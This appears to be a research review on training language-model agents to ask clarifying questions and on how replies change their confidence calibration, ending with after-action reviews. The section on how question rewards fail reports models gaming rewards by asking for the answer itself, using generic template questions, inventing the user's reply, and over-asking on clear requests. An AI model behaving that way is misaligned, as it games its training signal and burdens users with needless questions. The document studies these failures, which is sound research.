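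Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 26% to 46%, and its conversations became shorter. A simpler method that trains on pairs of conversations, one with clarification and one without, reached 45.7%, so the benefit doesn't depend on this particular reward or on reinforcement learning. The training and test data came from the same part of a dialogue dataset, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

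Rewarding success directly would avoid the need for a judge, but it takes a lot of compute. For CLARITI, each set of questions would require a full run of the coding agent, with up to 30 steps, and a failed run wouldn't show which question was the problem.

**Belief in the user's goal.** Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a reward similar to CIG. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, watches another agent handle customer-service requests in a benchmark called τ-Bench and can ask the user a question after each tool call. Its reward is:

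reward = average log P(user's true goal) after the reply − average log P(user's true goal) before the question

The average is over the tokens (pieces of words) in a written description of the goal, so goals with longer descriptions don't count for more. An agent that asks nothing scores exactly zero, and one that asks a question that only adds confusion scores below zero.

The researchers trained the model on retail requests and tested it with five different agents. The model asked 1.2 questions per task, and the agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained Qwen3-8B in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate to 23.0%. Most of the gain came from 50 airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 points on 115 retail tasks. The agent used in the detailed comparisons also had little room to improve, since it succeeded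 15.4% of the time with vague requests and only 18% when it received the user's full goal at the start.

Deng and colleagues' model scores its own questions as it trains. This setup worked badly for CIGAsk, but here the model's reward rose steadily. Deng and colleagues did not try a frozen scorer, so the two studies don't establish whether the scorer generally needs to be frozen.

When they rewarded only the probability after the reply, success fell to 12.8%. This is puzzling because the probability before the question is the same for every question the model tries at that moment, so subtracting it shouldn't change which one scores best. The two versions of the reward may have scored not asking a question differently, or the training runs may have varied.

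*CLAIM* (2026) uses a related signal to choose questions for its training data. It samples a model's answers before and after clarification, groups them by meaning, and picks the question that most reduces the variety of meanings. This method doesn't need a known correct answer, but a question can score well by leading the model to settle on a wrong answer.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train a model to ask about details missing from a request for an image. They take a detailed description of a photograph, hide between one and 15 details, and rewrite the rest as a short request. The model asks a few questions and then writes its own full description. Its reward is the share of hidden details that this description includes.

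When Qwen3-8B could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

Real users may stop answering at any time, so the researchers also trained a version with a simulated user whose patience ran out at an unpredictable point. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But with impatient users, it recovered 66% of the details, compared with 69% for the version trained with a patient user. When the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

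The main results are not directly comparable, because the tasks and measures of success differ:

| Study | Trained model | Before → after | Comparison | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | F1 0.31 → 0.80 | Training on examples: 0.58 | In 87% of ambiguous and 26% of clear cases |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 62% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 57% | At most two turns of questions |
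| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 22% without questions → 37% | GPT-5: 36% | 3.0 per task |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 26% → 46% | Claude Sonnet 4: 44% | Not reported; total turns fell from 8.1 to 5.8 |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 23.6% without questions → 27.3% | Untrained Qwen3-8B: 23.0% | 1.2 per task |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 28% → 78% of hidden details | None besides the untrained model | One per hidden detail |

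The trained models in these results are all small, with at most 8 billion parameters. A frontier model might gain less because it already asks better questions, or more because it can make better use of the answers. Deng and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility, since the strongest of their five agents gained more than the weakest from the same trained questioner.

### How question rewards fail

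Training only on incomplete requests gives a model no examples of when to answer without asking. After Zhao and colleagues' training, the model asked about 94% of vague requests in another test set, up from 65%, but the share of clear requests it handled without a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. These rates suggest that the test set had only about eight clear requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions. In the extreme case, a model asks questions and never answers. To prevent this, Andukuri and colleagues also trained their model on its own final responses.

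Penalising unhelpful questions during training can teach an agent not to ask them. On one software problem, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and GPT-5 Nano asked only for information already in the description. CLARITI asked no questions, probably because its training had penalised both kinds.

Rewarding an agent for making the correct answer more likely also encourages it to ask for the answer. In the financial example, a reply of "73,260" would help the frozen copy most. CIGAsk therefore instructs its simulated user never to state a number or reveal more than one piece of information at a time. Such rules are harder to write for other tasks. A software user's knowledge of "implementation details" may include which functions to change and how, and asking about those comes close to asking the user to solve the problem.

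If the simulated user reveals everything when asked "Can you tell me more?", the model doesn't need to work out what is missing. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulated user that gives information only in response to specific, relevant questions. Generic questions can also get high ratings from a language model judge. When Deng and colleagues replaced their reward with a language model's rating of question quality, the retail results stayed the same, but success on the unfamiliar airline tasks fell to 8%, below the 14% achieved without any questions. SpeakRL's judge worked much better, but it was tested on requests like those in its training data.

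Before reinforcement learning, CLARITI relied on template questions that would fit almost any bug report. The diversity check discourages this by comparing questions across different problems as well as within one set. Without CIGAsk's bonus, the model began writing a question and then a plausible reply to it, instead of waiting for the user.

A limit on the number of questions can encourage longer ones. In the image study, training added 22 to 37 words to the average question and 7 to 10 words to the average reply. Some of the recovered details may therefore have come from packing more into each question, which a count of questions would not show.

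A model can also learn habits that suit only its simulated user. When a weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, played the user in CIGAsk's training, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.68 and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions. In a check of eight cases, the weaker simulator's reply matched what the user meant only once. In one of the other seven, the model asked which period the user meant, and the simulator gave a whole year instead of the change between two quarters. Good questions that got wrong answers earned no reward, so training did less to encourage asking. A 7-billion-parameter simulator was right in all eight cases and led to almost the same results as GPT-4o.

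Changing the simulated user after training is a useful test. STaR-GATE's trained model still beat the original model when other language models played the user. But these simulated users were all cooperative, and human operators in the planning study withheld the decisive fact much more often than a simple simulated operator did.

### A test with real users

Of the studies in the table, only the image study reports a test with people. Pranav M R and colleagues preregistered a comparison between the untrained Qwen3-8B and the version trained with a patient simulated user. They analysed 456 rounds from 76 participants. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 of the model's questions before asking for the result.

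| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained model's questions led to about twice as much improvement as the other version's, in less time, although people read and wrote more words. The two versions did not differ significantly in rounds with zero or one answer. The advantage was clearest after three to five answers, which suggests that it came from the questions.

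People stopped sooner with the trained model, which the simulation did not predict. Its impatient user stopped at random, regardless of what the model asked, whereas real participants may have stopped once they felt the model had enough information. The researchers suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information it has not yet given.

The experiment did not test whether the model could decide when to ask, because it kept asking until the participant stopped it. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone planning a trip or commissioning software may not yet know what they want. None of these studies tested a trained questioner with real users on that kind of task.

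### Success without a forecast

The studies in the table measured task success or accuracy, the details an agent recovered, and how often or how well it asked questions. None of them had the agent forecast its own success. They are evidence that agents can learn to identify missing facts, ask for them and use the answers, but they do not show that this improves the agents' forecasts.

STaR-GATE, CIGAsk and Deng and colleagues' method all calculate the probability a model assigns to the correct response or goal. An agent can't use this calculation to forecast success on a new task because it requires knowing that response or goal. CLAIM's measure of variety doesn't require a correct answer, but it only measures how much the model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are right. AskBench's AskOverconfidence test concerns whether a model corrects an overconfident user's false claims,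 not whether the model itself is overconfident. Matsnev's agents report uncertainty while deciding whether to ask, but they are prompted to do this, not trained to.

Researchers could easily add a forecast to any of these experiments, and GRPO can reward accurate forecasts as well as good questions. They would again have to separate better forecasts from more frequent success. An agent that always forecast an 80% chance of success would have been overconfident by 54 points before SpeakRL's training and by 34 points afterwards, only because it succeeded more often.

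## What new information does to confidence

An agent that asks a useful question still has to use the answer in its work and change its forecast by the right amount. If its forecasts are calibrated both before and after the answer, then over many tasks:

change in average forecast = change in success rate

In the database example, the average forecast should stay at 50% if the agent keeps its script, but rise by 40 points if the agent adapts it, because the success rate rises by that much. If confidence rises by more than the success rate, the answer has pushed the agent towards overconfidence. Psychologists have studied this effect in people since the 1960s, and it also occurs in language models, though not always.

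### People with more facts

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges one patient's history in four parts and asked for their judgments after each part. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* recounts that their confidence rose substantially at each stage while their accuracy improved only modestly, so they became more overconfident as they read.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found the same pattern in three studies. In one, experts on college football predicted the winners of games without knowing which teams were playing. They saw six statistics about each team, such as the average number of yards gained, and made a prediction. They then saw six more and predicted again, until they had seen 30. The psychologist Art Markman gives the results in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes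 you more confident if not more accurate* (2011):

| Statistics seen | Correct predictions | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 68% | 5 points |
| 30 | 67% | 79% | 12 points |

The extra statistics improved accuracy slightly, so a well-calibrated forecaster would have raised their confidence from 68% to 72%. If everyone had stated the average confidence for every game, the Brier score would have been 0.236 with either six or 30 statistics, because overconfidence grew enough to cancel the gain in accuracy.

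Tsai and colleagues' explanation is that people don't allow for how little of the extra information they can use. Someone can read 30 statistics without being able to weigh them all, so confidence may depend on how much they have read and accuracy on how much they can use. Markman adds that people start to combine individual numbers into general impressions, such as how good a team's running defence is. With more numbers to choose from, they can also pick the ones that support their existing prediction.

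In both experiments, the researchers decided which facts people saw. An agent that asks questions is more like the horse-race handicappers Paul Slovic studied in the 1970s. According to Collins's *Additional information*, Slovic let them choose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables they most wanted from a list of 88 about horses and races. With five variables, they picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time. With 40, they still picked the winner 17% of the time but expected to be right more than 30% of the time. Choosing their own information did not protect them from overconfidence. The later variables may have added little because the handicappers had first asked for what they considered most useful.

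Extra information can make predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes an experiment in which basketball fans bet real money on games. They earned less when they knew the teams' names, yet believed the names helped.

But new information can also lower confidence. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, people who had only half the facts about a decision were more confident in their recommendation than people who had them all (71% against 65%). When some of the people with half the facts saw the rest, their confidence fell from 71% to 67%. This is closer to the effect that asking first is meant to have, because these people had not realised how much they were missing, and finding out made them more cautious. In the football and racing studies, by contrast, people knew that more statistics were coming, and each new batch could easily look like further support for their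 prediction.

*The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) reports that people who chose to collect more information performed better at estimation. They may also have been more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

### Hints given to models turn by turn

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on four open-weight models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen2.5. In one game, the model has to name a city from hints given one at a time. After every hint, the model makes a guess and the researchers measure its confidence in that guess. If the answer is Bogor, in Indonesia, the hints could be, in order, that the city is in Asia, is inland, has a tropical climate, and is in Southeast Asia.

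To write the dialogues, the researchers gave one language model the answer and had it give hints to a second model. After each hint, the second model guessed the answer and indicated whether any other answer was still possible. A game ended when the guess was correct and the second model indicated that no other answer was possible. The researchers discarded games that never reached this point, leaving 223 games about cities and 226 in the style of "twenty questions", with yes-or-no hints. They then showed these fixed dialogues to the four models. None of the models chose a question, so the experiment tests how confidence responds to information, not whether a model can find the information it needs.

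Two sets of quiz questions served as a contrast to the guessing games. Each quiz question has only one correct answer from the start but is hard to answer until easier clues arrive. The quizzes are therefore like a complete but difficult request, while the guessing games are like a request with missing context.

The researchers measured confidence in several ways:

- Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives for its answer.
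- Agreement is the share of repeated answers to the same prompt that match the guess.
- P(True), which comes from Kadavath and colleagues' earlier work, is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its guess is true or false.
- P(Sufficient), which is new, is the probability the model gives to the hints being sufficient to show that its guess is the only correct answer.

Because dialogues differ in length, the researchers expressed each turn as a fraction of the whole, so turn 3 of 6 and turn 4 of 8 both count as halfway. They measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy at each level of information, then averaged these gaps to get the information-level ECE, or InfoECE.

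They also measured whether confidence rose during a dialogue, using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of turns in which the later confidence is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For confidences of 40%, 50%, 45%, 60% and 70%, confidence rises in nine of the ten pairs and falls in one, so tau is 0.8. The table shows the results for the larger model of each family in the city game.

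| Measure of confidence | Llama 70B: InfoECE | Llama 70B: tau | Qwen 72B: InfoECE | Qwen 72B: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Agreement | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

Accuracy across all turns was low, at 19% for Llama and 16% for Qwen, because early hints leave many cities possible. By most measures, both models were far too confident while they still lacked the necessary facts. The P(Sufficient) measure did much better, especially with Llama.

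Across the four models, P(Sufficient) was better calibrated than agreement in six of eight tests on the guessing games but only three of eight on the quizzes. That makes sense because P(Sufficient) is based on a question about missing facts, and a model may have all the facts it needs and still be unable to work out the answer. The researchers' selection of games may also have helped, since each game ended when a model judged that only one answer was left.

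P(Sufficient) therefore seems more useful to an agent for deciding when to ask than for predicting success. Once the agent knows which version of the database a client runs, for example, it may have everything the client could tell it and still have a script that usually fails on that version.

InfoECE is also zero for a model that always states the average accuracy for each level of information, even if, like the forecaster who gave every task a 40% chance, the model can't tell likely successes from likely failures.

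Zhang and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign of reliability. This suits a guessing game, where the model can switch to a better guess after every hint, but it suits success forecasts less well. An agent that can't adapt its script should lower its forecast from 50% to 10% when it learns that its client runs version B, even though this correct change would count as a failure by Kendall's tau.

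The models seem to have taken in more of the hints than their confidence in their current guesses showed. When the researchers measured confidence in the correct city instead, tau for agreement with Llama 70B was 0.63 instead of 0.03. The correct city appeared more often among the samples as hints accumulated, while confidence in the current guess showed almost no trend. Measuring confidence in the correct city requires knowing the answer, so no one can use this measure in practice.

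### Hints without information

Confidence might rise because the model has learned something or just because the conversation is longer. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues replaced some hints with a placebo, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" followed by the answer "Yes." They compared confidence before the hint, after the placebo and after the real hint. In the city game, the average confidence of the two larger models was as follows.

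| Measure | Llama 70B: before | Placebo | Real hint | Qwen 72B: before | Placebo | Real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 71% | 74% | 84% | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| Agreement | 52% | 53% | 72% | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| P(True) | 88% | 88% | 95% | 52% | 67% | 81% |
| P(Sufficient) | 14% | 3% | 28% | 65% | 53% | 52% |

Most of these measures responded mainly to real hints, but P(True) was less dependable. After a placebo, Qwen's P(True) rose by 15 points, and the smaller Llama model's rose from 74% to 85%, slightly more than after a real hint. Across all models, measures and both guessing games, confidence changed significantly in 27 of 40 comparisons with a real hint and 18 of 40 with a placebo.

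Zhang and colleagues regard P(Sufficient) as the best measure because it tends to fall after a useless hint. But an uninformative reply should normally leave confidence unchanged, so Llama's drop from 14% to 3% is also an error, though a more cautious one. Qwen's P(Sufficient) fell by about the same amount after real hints as after useless ones, so the drop didn't indicate whether a hint was useful.

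The form of the information also affected confidence. When the researchers replaced the dialogue with a short summary of the same hints, accuracy changed by less than one point on average, but P(Sufficient) fell from 63% to 13% for the smaller Qwen model in twenty questions, and stated confidence rose from 81% to 88% for Llama 70B in the city game. An agent that condenses a long conversation before forecasting might therefore give a different forecast from the same facts. Matsnev cites a survey in which Oh and colleagues observe that agents' stated confidence becomes more inflated and less reliable as their context grows.

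### Choosing questions and staying calibrated

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. The system learns about a person or object by asking questions, then predicts the answers to other questions. In one application, it gives a student a few maths problems and predicts how the student will do on others.

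The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on records of many students' answers. They put each student's answers in random order and trained the model to predict each one from the answers before it. With a new student, the system then works as follows:

1. It takes a set of possible questions and a separate set of target questions whose answers it wants to predict.
2. For each possible question, it simulates the answers the student might give.
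3. It calculates how much each answer would reduce its uncertainty about the target questions.
4. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain, adds the real answer to its record, and repeats.

For example, if a student misses a problem on dividing decimals, the system can ask about division and decimals separately. It may find that the student divides well but struggles with decimals.

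The researchers tested the system on maths students, on respondents to political surveys, and on a version of twenty questions with 800 objects. In each trial, it could choose from 20 questions and had to predict the answers to five others. After one, four and eight questions, its stated probabilities were close to the observed frequencies in all three areas. Its confidence and accuracy both rose as it asked more questions. This meets the calibration rule at the start of the section, which the football experts failed to do.

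Training probably explains most of the calibration. The model was trained to give high probability to the answers people actually gave, which amounts to training on a proper scoring rule. It was also trained on answers in random order, which prepared it to predict from many different combinations of facts.

Training also determined whether choosing questions helped. In games of twenty questions, the researchers compared questions chosen for their expected information gain with questions chosen at random. The chosen questions improved the trained model's accuracy considerably, but they reduced the original Llama model's accuracy by almost 15% on hard targets, meaning answers that fewer than 30% of the objects share. A model that simulates replies badly will pick questions that would be informative only if its simulations were accurate. Wang and colleagues prove a related guarantee of good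 real-world performance, which holds only if the model's simulated answers are close enough to real ones.

The trained system gained most where the answers were unusual. On the maths student and twenty questions tasks, its relative improvement over asking random questions was more than ten times as large on hard targets as on all targets. An agent can often guess the common case correctly without asking, so a question is most useful when the case is unusual, such as when a client has an unusual database.

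Planning several questions ahead also worked better than choosing the best next question each time, although it takes more computation.

However, the system predicts what someone else will answer, not whether it will succeed at a task. An agent forecasting its own success also has to judge how well it will use the information. Wang and colleagues' system could learn from thousands of earlier answers to the same questions, while an agent with a new client may have no comparable record. The questions also came from a prepared list, so the system never had to identify an unknown that was missing from it.

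### Questions whose answers did not help

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) provides the clearest unfavourable case. In each round, a person describes one of three grids of coloured squares, and a model must work out which one they mean. If the model is unsure, it can ask a question. The researchers measured confidence as the share of five sampled answers that matched the most common one.

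Qwen-72B asked questions about 116 of the test rounds, and one of the researchers answered them as a cooperative speaker would. For instance, after the description "Middle square is dark purple", the model asked which grid the person meant. The researcher replied that it was the one with the darkest purple in the middle, and the model switched from the wrong grid to the right one.

Such successes were not typical. The table compares the same rounds before and after the replies, grouped by how similar the grids looked.

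| Similarity of the grids | Accuracy before → after | Confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 70% → 78% | 86% → 86% |
| Mixed | 76% → 65% | 89% → 88% |
| Clearly different | 86% → 79% | 87% → 96% |
| All | 77.6% → 74.1% | 87.1% → 90.2% |

The overall fall in accuracy amounts to four of the 116 rounds, so it could easily be chance. But the replies did not improve accuracy enough to justify greater confidence, and the model's overconfidence grew from 10 to 16 points. In the easiest rounds, confidence rose by nearly 10 points while accuracy fell by 7.

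Poor questions explain only part of the result. Most of the questions were irrelevant to the task, but instead of answering those literally, the researcher gave a clearer or more detailed description of the grid. The model therefore received useful information even after a bad question, and its difficulty in using that information must explain some of the result. The model also asked about many rounds it would have got right anyway. Before the replies, it was right in 78% of the rounds it asked about, compared with 77% overall, which left only 26 errors for the replies to correct.

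GPT-5-mini was much better at choosing when to ask. It asked in 13% of rounds, and in those rounds its original answers were right only 71% of the time, compared with 91% overall. Its confidence was hardly any lower, at 96% compared with 99%. The decision to ask was therefore a better warning of failure than the confidence measure. The researchers did not answer GPT-5-mini's questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether replies would have made it more accurate or merely more confident.

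Su and Healey (2026) report a similar gap between asking and answering in *Clarification Is Not Enough*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on conversations about financial tables and reports, some of which contained ambiguous questions. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification. Afterwards, they asked for it on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous questions and almost never on the clear ones.

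The answers improved much less. When the models correctly asked about an ambiguous question, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%. Across all ambiguous questions, including those where the models should have asked but didn't, Llama answered 19% correctly and Qwen 13%. Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is the main remaining bottleneck.

Their experiment doesn't completely separate bad questions from bad use of the replies. A simulated user gave the missing information only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset, and otherwise replied "irrelevant". A model could therefore get credit for deciding to ask even if it asked about the wrong thing and had to answer without the missing fact. To separate the two faults, the researchers would have to report accuracy only for conversations in which the user supplied the fact.

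The low scores also reflect how the models learned. CIGAsk, which rewarded correct answers as well as useful questions, did much better with Qwen2.5-7B on similar financial questions. The two results are not directly comparable, because CIGAsk's F1 score also covers clear questions and is a more forgiving measure. But they suggest a small model can learn to use replies if training rewards it for doing so. Adding more conversations gave Su and Healey only modest gains, and adding written reasoning sometimes made performance worse.

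These results also matter for forecasting. An agent that has asked a sensible question may treat the problem as solved, but its chance of success depends on several further steps:

P(success after asking) = P(useful reply) × P(success | useful reply) + P(no useful reply) × P(success | no useful reply)

Suppose an agent asks a question and gets a useful reply 60% of the time and an unhelpful one otherwise. It succeeds at the task 80% of the time after a useful reply and 20% of the time after an unhelpful one. Before it asks, it should forecast a 56% chance of success. After the reply, it should forecast 80% if the reply was useful and 20% if it wasn't. If it forecasts 80% after every reply, it will be overconfident by 24 points on average, even though 80% is the right forecast after a useful reply.

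### Replies that are wrong

The replies so far have been true, even when they were unhelpful, but real users can be mistaken or push a model to accept something false. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this pressure by asking a model a factual question, then sending it a message that tried to persuade it to change its answer. Their measure, ECE@T, is the ordinary expected calibration error computed separately for each turn of the conversation, so ECE@2 covers only the answers after the persuasive message.

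When confidence was based on the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the words of its answer, the model's ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.26 on one set of questions, from 0.07 to 0.22 on another, and from 0.24 to 0.35 on a third. The model often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and far more rarely from a wrong one to a correct one. On average, it switched from right to wrong in 24% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

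Confidence can still be reliable after a reply. A small additional network, trained on the outcomes of earlier answers, kept ECE below 0.10 at every turn for the three models tested. But a correction fitted only to first answers may no longer work after a reply, because the relationship between confidence and accuracy has changed. For example, the curve that Ding and colleagues fitted to a model's confidence before it looked anything up might need refitting for use afterwards.

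Clarifying questions usually ask for facts about the user's situation, which the user should know better than the agent. An agent is therefore right to give the reply considerable weight, but not to treat it as certain. Suppose a client names the wrong database version with probability e, and the agent keeps its original script. If the agent believes every reply, it forecasts 90% after "version A" and 10% after "version B". Its expected Brier score is:

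0.09 + 0.64e

The score is 0.09 with no mistaken replies, as before. *PersonaCUABench* recorded contradictory replies at a rate of 9%, which would raise the score to about 0.15. If 25% of replies are wrong, the score is 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% without asking. Above that rate, an agent that believes every reply would forecast better by not asking.

An agent that knows the error rate can avoid this. If a quarter of replies are wrong, it should forecast 70% after "version A" and 30% after "version B", which gives an expected score of 0.21. Even unreliable replies are useful if the agent moves its forecast only as far as they justify.

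*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated disagreeing with the model from proposing a different answer, although persuasive messages usually do both. Users could ask again, agree with the model, say it was wrong, or supply a correct or false answer. Models changed their answers mainly when the message contained another answer. Correct answers fixed many errors, and plausible wrong ones introduced many. Just saying "I think that's wrong" made answers less stable but rarely corrected them.

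Some errors were very hard to remove without stating the answer. Qwen2.5-7B still got 81 trivia questions wrong when the user asked a second time. Asking repeatedly fixed two, and starting a new conversation fixed none. When the user gave the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75–95% of cases, depending on the wording. By Tran's main scoring method, a sentence retrieved from a reference text fixed 67–76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer, but at most 12% if it did not.

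If agents behave the same way, clarifying questions may be less useful, because a user can usually supply a fact but not the finished solution. However, trivia is an especially hard case. A model that doesn't know who painted a picture can't deduce the painter from most related facts, whereas an agent that learns the database version can often work out what to change in its script. Tran's result shows that models readily copy an answer, but it doesn't rule out that they can sometimes reason from a fact.

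Tran also found that different measures of confidence moved in different directions during the same conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed the same or rose, while the probability of the answer's words often increased. The same message could therefore improve ECE under one measure, worsen it under another, and leave it unchanged under a third. Any claim that new information improves or worsens calibration has to specify which measure of confidence it uses. The agent's stated forecast is the measure that matters to a user deciding whether to let it try a task.

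### Why some updates work better than others

The relevance of the question matters, but it doesn't explain everything, because good information is not enough to produce a good forecast. Wang, Zollo and colleagues' system chose questions for what they would reveal about its targets, while most of Qwen-72B's questions in the reference games were irrelevant. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues' models received hints that another model had written to be helpful, and most measures of their confidence were still badly calibrated.

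Training on outcomes looks more important. Wang, Zollo and colleagues trained their model to predict real answers from whatever it had learned so far, and the network that withstood persuasion also learned from right and wrong answers. The models in the other experiments had no such training for the confidence they reported. The tasks and measures also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the pattern fits the football study, in which people made many predictions without feedback that would show them how little the extra statistics helped.

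The knowledge a forecast requires also depends on what is being predicted. To predict its own success, an agent needs a good model of both the task and itself, whereas predicting a student's next answer requires a good model of the student. A reply about the client's database improves only the agent's knowledge of the task.

For the same reason, an agent's forecast can be better calibrated before it asks than after. Suppose that the script works 60% of the time on A and 40% on B, but the agent believes the figures are 90% and 10%. Without asking, it forecasts 50%, which is right on average. After asking, it forecasts 90% or 10%, and is wrong by 30 points either way. Its expected Brier score rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The fact it learned was true and relevant, but the agent overestimated how much it mattered.

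### Comparing forecasts with and without asking

None of these experiments compares an agent's forecasts of its own success before and after training it to ask. Wang, Zollo and colleagues come closest in one respect, since their trained system had better Brier scores than two alternatives. But those alternatives differed from it in both training and choice of questions, and the system was forecasting other people's answers, not its own success. Matsnev's agents could ask for clarification and were still overconfident. Their confidence was useful for ranking attempts, but an agent that asks evidently still needs its forecasts corrected.

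A fair comparison would also need to distinguish hearing the answer from noticing the question. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, improved calibration without asking users anything. Their example is the question "Who is the original artist of Sound of Silence?", which could refer to Simon & Garfunkel's music from 1966 or Dami Im's song from 2016. The system has a model list all the plausible answers several times, then uses the pattern of answers to estimate whether the question is ambiguous. It calculates its confidence in an answer as:

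confidence ∝ frequency of the answer × P(question is not ambiguous)

If an answer makes up 80% of the samples but there is a 50% chance that the question is ambiguous, the system's confidence is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.8. Confidence falls because the system has detected that context may be missing, even though it has learned nothing new about what the user meant.

Training an agent to ask for missing context might improve its forecasts by making it better at noticing when context is missing. It would then lower its forecast whether or not anyone replied. To measure the value of the replies, researchers could keep the trained agent, the questions and the plan the same, and vary only whether the agent gets the real reply, a placebo or no reply before it forecasts. If its forecasts were just as good without the real reply, the benefit would have come from recognising the gap.

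## After-action review and what it teaches about missing context

Once a task is over, an agent can find out whether the facts it lacked made any difference. An after-action review is a structured way to do this. People compare what they planned with what happened, work out why the two differed, and decide what to change. The practice began in the US military, and hospitals, airlines and businesses now use it.

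### The Army's questions

A review has four parts, according to the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013):

1. Go over what was supposed to happen.
2. Establish what did happen, from as many viewpoints as possible.
3. Decide what went right and what went wrong.
4. Decide how to do the task differently next time, and who will make the change.

The third part implies a question about causes, which the U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports* asks outright: "Why did it occur?"

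A review can be simple. In the guide's example, a squad has just destroyed an enemy observation post. The squad leader lays out pinecones to stand for the soldiers, and the squad talks through the contact with the enemy from start to finish. Larger exercises have observers who write down times, places and names as events happen. The guide warns leaders not to let the review become a critique, in which one person lists what was wrong, because soldiers remember more when they work out the causes themselves.

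The first part of the review, what was supposed to happen, is usually already written down in the operations order or the training schedule, so nobody has to reconstruct the plan from memory after learning how it turned out. The last part depends on someone acting on the lesson. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announces a newer circular with a chapter on follow-up, such as retraining and changes to standard procedures. For an agent, follow-up would mean changing the unknowns it lists, the questions it asks or the forecasts it makes.

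### What the meta-analyses measured

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. On average, those with a review scored 0.79 standard deviations higher than those without one (Cohen's d = 0.79). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person or team with a review does better than about 79% of those without one.

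Keiser and Arthur compare their result with a 2013 meta-analysis, which found an effect of 0.67 on task performance. The meta-analysis covered 46 samples, and the average review lasted 18 minutes. An effect of that size corresponds to a move from the 50th percentile to the 75th, though people often misquote it as a 25% improvement in performance. Without three unusually large results, the effect falls to 0.54. The effect was also much larger when people rated the performance (1.07) than when researchers measured it objectively (0.58), and many of the studies did not assign participants at random. The benefit is probably real but may be smaller than the headline figures.

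Keiser and Arthur's analysis found that reviews were consistently more effective when they focused on whoever was meant to improve, with teams reviewing the team's work and individuals reviewing their own. An objective record of the event, such as a video, also consistently helped, especially when participants led the review themselves. More structure helped in the military but made little difference in healthcare. The earlier analysis, however, found almost no benefit from video.

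An agent already has the objective record, because its log contains every command and reply, but it may lack an outside view. The 2013 analysis counted reflection as a debrief only if it drew on at least one other source, such as an observer or objective data. A model that rereads its own work without learning whether it succeeded would not be debriefing under that definition.

Neither meta-analysis shows that reviews make people better at predicting their own success. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for child-welfare agencies of Keiser and Arthur's work, lists the outcomes as attitudes, knowledge, processes such as communication, and task performance. It includes confidence among the attitudes that reviews improve, but it does not list calibration, and greater confidence is an improvement only if performance has risen to match it.

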